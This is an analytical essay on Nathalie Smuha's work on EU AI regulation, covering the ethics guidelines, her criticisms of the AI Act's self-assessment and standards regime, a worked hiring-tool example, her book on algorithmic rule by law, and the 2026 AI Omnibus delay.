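A serious objection is that societal harm is hard to measure. A legal standard needs criteria that someone can check, and damage to the rule of law can't be measured the way oil in a river can. Smuha raises this problem herself and answers that even an abstract interest can be divided into more concrete elements, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index, which compares countries. Such an index might show that the rule of law in a country is weakening, but it could hardly show that one authority's software was to blame, especially if the harm builds up from many systems, as she says it does.

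Her procedural rights largely avoid this difficulty. A court can check whether an authority published an assessment without measuring the state of democracy. But these rights mainly ensure that the authority considers the harm and listens to objections, and it could do both conscientiously and still use the system.

Smuha is also unsure whether the EU has the power to do all this, since it can legislate only where its treaties allow. Its first environmental laws relied on its general power over the internal market, and the treaties gave it a specific environmental power only later. In 2021 she left open whether the Commission's legal basis for regulating AI would cover harms that had little to do with the market or personal data.

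### Did the expert group change the Commission's mind?

Smuha's account of the Commission's attitude to new law has changed over time. In 2019 she stressed that the Commission had declared no moratorium on new law. In their 2025 chapter, Smuha and Yeung write that it at first "resisted calls for the introduction of new laws". The GDPR had only just taken effect, and EU policymakers believed it would guard against the risks of AI and could not, politically, treat it as outdated. Smuha and Yeung also write that the Commission set up the expert group "in keeping with industry's stern warning" that regulation would stifle innovation. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, a short commentary published with the AI Act in the journal *International Legal Materials*, Smuha writes that "no new regulation was envisaged" at the time.

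These statements are compatible, because the Commission could resist new laws without declaring a moratorium, but the emphasis changed considerably. In 2019 Smuha mentioned the lack of a moratorium to reassure readers that the Commission was not using ethics to delay regulation. In 2025 she and Yeung wrote that the Commission chose voluntary guidelines partly in line with what industry wanted, which is close to what the critics had suspected.

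The introductory note is worded a little too strongly. In its 2018 strategy, the Commission had stressed the need to assess whether existing laws were adequate, and it had asked the expert group for advice on new laws. The Commission may have had no plan for an AI law, but it had not ruled one out.

The two later texts also disagree about the group's influence. In the note, Smuha lists three things that led the Commission "to change course": the legal gaps the expert group had pointed out, demands from civil society organisations, and some companies' wish for legal certainty. In the chapter, she and Yeung write of the Recommendations: "Whether a catalyst or not, we will never know". Von der Leyen announced her plan to legislate only a few weeks after the Recommendations came out.

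The note and the chapter are inconsistent, since the note states as fact a cause that the chapter treats as unknowable. Smuha probably did not change her mind, because both texts appeared in 2025, she cites the chapter in the note, and the note covers the causes in a single sentence.

The evidence better supports the chapter's cautious account. The timing is suggestive, but von der Leyen also faced political pressure from elsewhere. At the G20 summit in June 2019, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, said that the next Commission should deliver AI regulation similar to the GDPR, as Smuha records in her article on regulatory competition.

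The three causes in the note are also hard to separate, because civil society and industry were putting pressure on the Commission from inside the expert group as well as from outside it. In April 2019 the digital rights organisation Access Now and the consumer organisations BEUC and ANEC, all members of the group, jointly called for turning the Guidelines into "tangible rights for people". IBM, which had a representative in the group, also publicly called for binding regulation. The group's influence on the content of the rules is easier to trace, because the Commission drew on the Guidelines' seven requirements in its February 2020 White Paper, which set out its plans for a law.

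## What does she think of the AI Act?

Smuha welcomes the AI Act as binding law but doubts that it will protect people well. She mainly objects that the EU regulated AI much as it regulates toys and lifts, and left companies to judge for themselves whether their systems respect fundamental rights.

### From the Guidelines to the Act

The Commission's February 2020 White Paper limited the planned duties to high-risk AI systems. Companies would check these systems before selling them, as makers of medical devices and radio equipment already did. Smuha and Yeung write that the Commission largely overlooked the expert group's advice to protect democracy and the rule of law, and ignored the group's call for a precautionary approach to unacceptable risks.

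In April 2021, the Commission proposed prohibiting some practices outright. It kept the product-safety checks and put most of the duties on providers, the organisations that develop AI systems or have them developed and put them on the market. It gave fewer duties to deployers, who use the systems, and no rights to the people affected. During the negotiations, the Council added a way for providers to take their own systems out of the high-risk category. The Parliament accepted this but pressed for remedies and for assessments of the impact on fundamental rights. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

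The AI Act prohibits certain practices, sets requirements for high-risk systems, and imposes lighter transparency duties on systems such as chatbots. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules. Social scoring, which was one of the proposed red lines, is now illegal, but only if it leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the context the data came from.

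The Guidelines themselves appear in the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede a law's articles. Under recital 7, the rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. Recital 27 lists all seven requirements and describes them as non-binding. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own. The duties are in the articles, and they match the seven requirements unevenly:

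| Requirement in the Guidelines | Main duty for high-risk systems | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can oversee the system effectively (Article 14) | Only some deployers must assess the impact on fundamental rights |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 9 and 15) | The provider decides which remaining risks are acceptable |
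| Privacy and data governance | Data quality and governance (Article 10) | Privacy is left mainly to the GDPR |
| Transparency | Documentation, logs and instructions (Articles 11 to 13) | The instructions are for deployers, not the people affected |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Monitoring data for bias (Article 10) | No general duty to consult the people affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No separate duty | The Act defines risk by health, safety and fundamental rights |
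| Accountability | Records, quality management and registration | No outside audit for most systems |

The one requirement in the ethics guidelines that has no duty of its own in the Act is the one closest to Smuha's work on societal harm. The Act mentions democracy and the rule of law, but she and Yeung dismiss the references that the Parliament added as "little more than rhetorical flourishes".

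### What she asked for in 2021

Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues (2021), in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*, responded to the proposal within four months. Yeung was one of the seven authors. They took up the "lawful" part of Trustworthy AI and set out what a law would have to do to make AI "legally trustworthy":

- Protect fundamental rights, by making the right people responsible for the harms and wrongs of AI.
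- Uphold the rule of law, with coherent rules that authorities can enforce.
- Support democracy, by giving the public information and a say in how AI is used.

They "very warmly" welcomed the proposal but concluded that it failed on all three counts. Their basic objection was to how it handled rights. Normally, anyone who interferes with a fundamental right must justify it by showing that it is necessary and proportionate for a narrowly defined purpose. Under the proposal, a provider would instead estimate the risk to rights, reduce it, and decide whether the remaining risk was "acceptable".

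Smuha and her co-authors wanted more independent checks before a system went on the market. They asked for individuals to have the right to complain, contest a system's use and seek redress, and for public consultation on the high-risk list and the technical standards. They also wanted to ban emotion recognition by the police and other public bodies with coercive powers.

Some of this is in the final Act. Anyone can complain to a national authority, and people affected by most of the listed high-risk systems can ask for an explanation. Public bodies must assess the impact on fundamental rights before using such a system. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but doesn't ban its use by the police. Most providers still check their own systems. The Parliament had pushed for several of these changes, and it is unclear whether the response influenced the Parliament.

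Smuha and her co-authors judged the proposal against political ideals rather than the EU's treaties, and accepted that its legal basis might not allow every amendment they wanted. So the Commission may not have had the power to use this law to fill some of the gaps they found.

### Fixed lists and self-assessment

By 2025 the Act's text was final, and Smuha and Yeung concluded that it offered little more than "motherhood and apple pie", meaning principles that nobody opposes. According to a note in their chapter, Smuha was mainly responsible for the sections on the Act's history and substance, and Yeung, who had been a member of the expert group, for the part on enforcement. Both put their names to the whole chapter, but the evidence about toys and breast implants is in Yeung's part.

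Smuha criticises the Act's fixed lists. Apart from products that already have their own safety laws, a system is high-risk only if its use appears in Annex III, under one of eight headings such as employment, education or law enforcement. The Commission can add uses under a heading, but a new heading requires new legislation. A harmful use that nobody foresaw may therefore escape the rules. Rangone and Megale (2025), in *Risks Without Rights*, make the same criticism and point out that the spread of large language models forced legislators to reopen the text before it was finished. Member states can't easily fill the gaps either, because the Act is meant to prevent them from adding stricter rules.

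A list gives companies certainty because they can look up whether their products are on it. Smuha and Yeung argue that the Act reduces this certainty by letting the provider of a listed system decide that the system poses no significant risk.

Yeung's part traces the enforcement system to an approach the EU has used for products since 1985. The law sets general requirements, European standards bodies work out the details, and the producer declares that the product complies and attaches a CE mark. Most providers of Annex III systems can do the same, and only certain biometric systems need outside verification. Public authorities step in afterwards if they have reason to suspect a problem. Medicines, by contrast, need approval before anyone can sell them.

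### Can engineers write standards for human rights?

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the harmonised standards for high-risk AI. A provider may ignore these standards, but one that follows them is presumed to have complied with the Act, and anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise. Smuha and Yeung therefore expect the standards to determine how much protection people actually get.

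They doubt that these bodies are suited to the job. Large companies tend to dominate the committees, whose experts are mostly engineers and computer scientists. Civil society groups can take part but often lack the money and time. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard.

The deeper problem is that CENELEC's rules call for "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods", while a judge deciding whether someone has violated a right has to look at the circumstances of the case. Smuha and Yeung draw on the trial of the expert group's assessment list, where most respondents were "mystified" by the requirement to consider fundamental rights at all.

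Some aspects of a right can be measured. For example, a test can show that recruitment software rejects women more often than men with similar qualifications, but not how large a difference is acceptable or whether the employer has a good reason for the criterion that causes it. A standard could usefully require the test, but if it also set an acceptable difference, the committee would be making a decision that normally belongs to legislators and courts.

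### What the toy recalls can prove

In her part, Yeung cites a 2018 study by Derek Larson and Sara Jordan, who compared toy recalls in the EU, where makers certify their own toys, with those in the United States, where an independent body must verify them. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. They concluded that self-assessment fails to keep unsafe products off the market.

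The difference is large, but a recall happens only when someone finds a defect and acts on it. The number of recalls also depends on how many toys are on sale, how strict the safety rules are and how hard the authorities look. A country that never inspected toys might have hardly any recalls, so the ratio alone can't show how much of the difference self-certification caused. Yeung's part also mentions earlier studies that found more injuries among workers under self-assessment. Those studies are better evidence, because injuries happen whether or not an inspector is looking.

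Harm from AI can also be harder to detect than harm from toys. A laboratory can find toxic paint on a toy, but nobody may notice that an AI system treats one group of people unfairly. This could make self-assessment riskier for AI than for toys, and it means that a low number of AI recalls would not show that the Act was working.

The other case in Yeung's part is the French company PIP, which made breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical grade that EU law required. About 40,000 women in France received them, and possibly ten times as many across Europe and the rest of the world. A German certification body, rather than PIP itself, had approved the company's quality management system, but it was not required to inspect the implants.

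The PIP case shows that an outside check can fail too if the auditor looks only at paperwork. Under the AI Act, outside certifiers also assess the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Extending their role to more systems would help only if they also examined how the systems behave.

### How the Act would apply to a hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants from their CVs and sends the employer the ten best. Annex III of the Act covers systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates, and the European Commission's web page on the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

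The provider might try to rely on Article 6(3), which exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But under the same article, a listed system always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them, for example to predict their performance at work. Software that scores applicants does this, so it can't use the exemption. A tool that only converts CVs to a common format might qualify.

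Smuha and Yeung do not mention the profiling rule when they criticise the exemption, so the loophole for hiring tools looks wider than it is. Still, the provider is the first to decide whether its software profiles people. The AI Omnibus, the 2026 law amending the Act, has also made a wrong decision harder for outsiders to spot. According to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a group of digital rights organisations, providers must still register a system they have exempted, but the public entry no longer has to give their reasons or the countries where they sell it.

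If the provider accepts that its tool is high-risk, it has to check its data for bias, document the system, and make sure that people can oversee it. But it might test for bias against women and never consider applicants with gaps in their CVs because of illness. It could then judge the remaining risk acceptable, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and register the tool without anyone else having to look at the tests.

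An applicant who has recovered from cancer is then rejected. Under the Act, the employer must tell her that it uses such a system, and she can ask what part it played in the decision. She can also complain to the national authority, which can demand the provider's documentation and, if that is not enough, have the system tested. It could order the provider to withdraw the tool. But the Act does not entitle her to compensation or a new decision, so she would have to seek those under discrimination or data protection law. The authority may also be the first body outside the two companies to examine the tool.

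A public authority using the same software would have to assess its impact on fundamental rights first. An ordinary private employer would not.

### *Algorithmic Rule by Law*

Smuha's book is about public authorities using algorithms to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. She argues that this can turn the rule of law, which limits government power, into rule *by* law, where law is merely an instrument of that power.

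A rule on welfare benefits is written in general terms, and the official applying it can take account of unusual cases. To automate the rule, a developer has to choose one interpretation in advance and apply it to everyone. Smuha identifies five dangers in *Conclusions* (2024), the book's last chapter. Authorities put technical efficiency ahead of other values, developers gain power over what the law means in practice, and officials lose the discretion to correct unjust results. Courts and parliaments find it harder to hold the government to account. The whole legal system also becomes vulnerable, because a later government can change the software quickly and for everyone at once.

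The rule of law can erode this way without bad intentions. Smuha (2026), in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, gives the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of negligence and Hungary's plan to use facial recognition at Pride events as an example of deliberate misuse. FEPS's *Algorithmic Rule by Law* (2026), a review of the book, adds that this erosion can happen even in countries with the highest scores for democracy. Smuha stresses that she is describing a worst case and that not every use of algorithms leads to it. In the Dutch case, she says, the policy was already harsh and the software made it worse.

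She credits the AI Act with imposing requirements before a system comes into use, but finds that it "entirely ignores" the particular risks to the rule of law. The Act mostly gives public and private providers the same duties, although only public authorities exercise the power of the state. *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* similarly notes that the Act has no chapter on how public authorities use AI. Smuha also finds it ironic that the Act, by relying on lists and technical standards, treats the protection of rights as a checklist, the same mistake she finds in the software.

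"Entirely ignores" is too strong. Annex III includes AI used for welfare benefits, policing, asylum and the courts, and public bodies must also assess the impact on fundamental rights. But these rules mainly protect the individuals affected. An authority could treat each applicant acceptably and still use a system that no court or parliament can scrutinise, and the Act does little to address that.

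Because it was too late to redesign the Act, she recommends interpreting it as protectively as possible, for example by inviting public comments during impact assessments. She also wants judges to be able to examine how a system was designed, and asks whether governments should keep algorithms out of some decisions altogether.

### The opposite criticism

Other critics think the Act demands too much. Vera Lúcia Raposo, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), argues that the Act emphasised fundamental rights at the expense of innovation and could weaken Europe's AI industry. She adds that complicated rules favour companies with enough lawyers, money and time to deal with them, and doubts that such rules protect rights any better.

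In her introductory note to the Act, Smuha says that some critics find its burdens too heavy, while others find it still "woefully insufficient" against the risks of AI. She comments briefly that "both stances reflect valid concerns", but does not say which burdens she considers excessive. The two views are compatible, since a company can spend a great deal on documentation that does little for the people affected.

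Raposo and Smuha even object to some of the same provisions. Both criticise the threshold for general-purpose models, under which a model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Smuha and Yeung call it rather arbitrary, because models that need less computation can be dangerous too, while Raposo says that few developers can tell with confidence whether a model exceeds it. Both also doubt the standards. Raposo worries that they are unfinished and have to fit fields as different as healthcare and policing. Raposo would presumably want simpler rules, whereas Smuha wants more independent control.

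### The AI Omnibus and the postponed test

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Euronews reported in *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that the Commission blamed the delay partly on member states that had not implemented the Act. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the trade association Digitaleurope supported a postponement, arguing that companies could not realistically comply while the standards were unfinished, guidance was pending and some countries were still setting up their authorities.

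The Parliament and the Council agreed on a text on 7 May 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules for Annex III systems, including hiring tools, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also removed AI in machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime, leaving it to the law on machinery, and extended some of the concessions for small companies to firms with up to 750 employees.

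The Omnibus also added a prohibition, which takes effect in December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Raposo, who considers most of the Omnibus cosmetic, calls this "a good rule". EDRi accepts that the harm is real but says legislators rushed the ban through the wrong procedure. It opposed the Omnibus as a whole for weakening safeguards before they had started to apply.

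In an article of 25 June 2026, seven weeks after the agreement, Smuha calls the EU's legal framework, including the AI Act, "deficient" against the dangers described in her book. She does not mention the Omnibus, so the article does not show what she thinks of the delay.

The delay does mean that her criticism will take longer to test. In their 2025 chapter, she and Yeung wrote that there would be no evidence of the Act's effectiveness until the end of 2026, because most of its provisions would not apply until then. It is now the end of 2026, but the duties that worried them most will not apply for another year. Useful evidence on hiring tools and other Annex III systems is now unlikely before 2028.

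Even then, the evidence will be incomplete. EDRi points out that systems already on the market before December 2027 may escape the high-risk duties unless their providers substantially modify them, which gives companies a reason to launch early. Older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, so evidence on the public sector, the subject of Smuha's book, may take longest to arrive. The first eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but they provide no evidence on whether self-assessment works.
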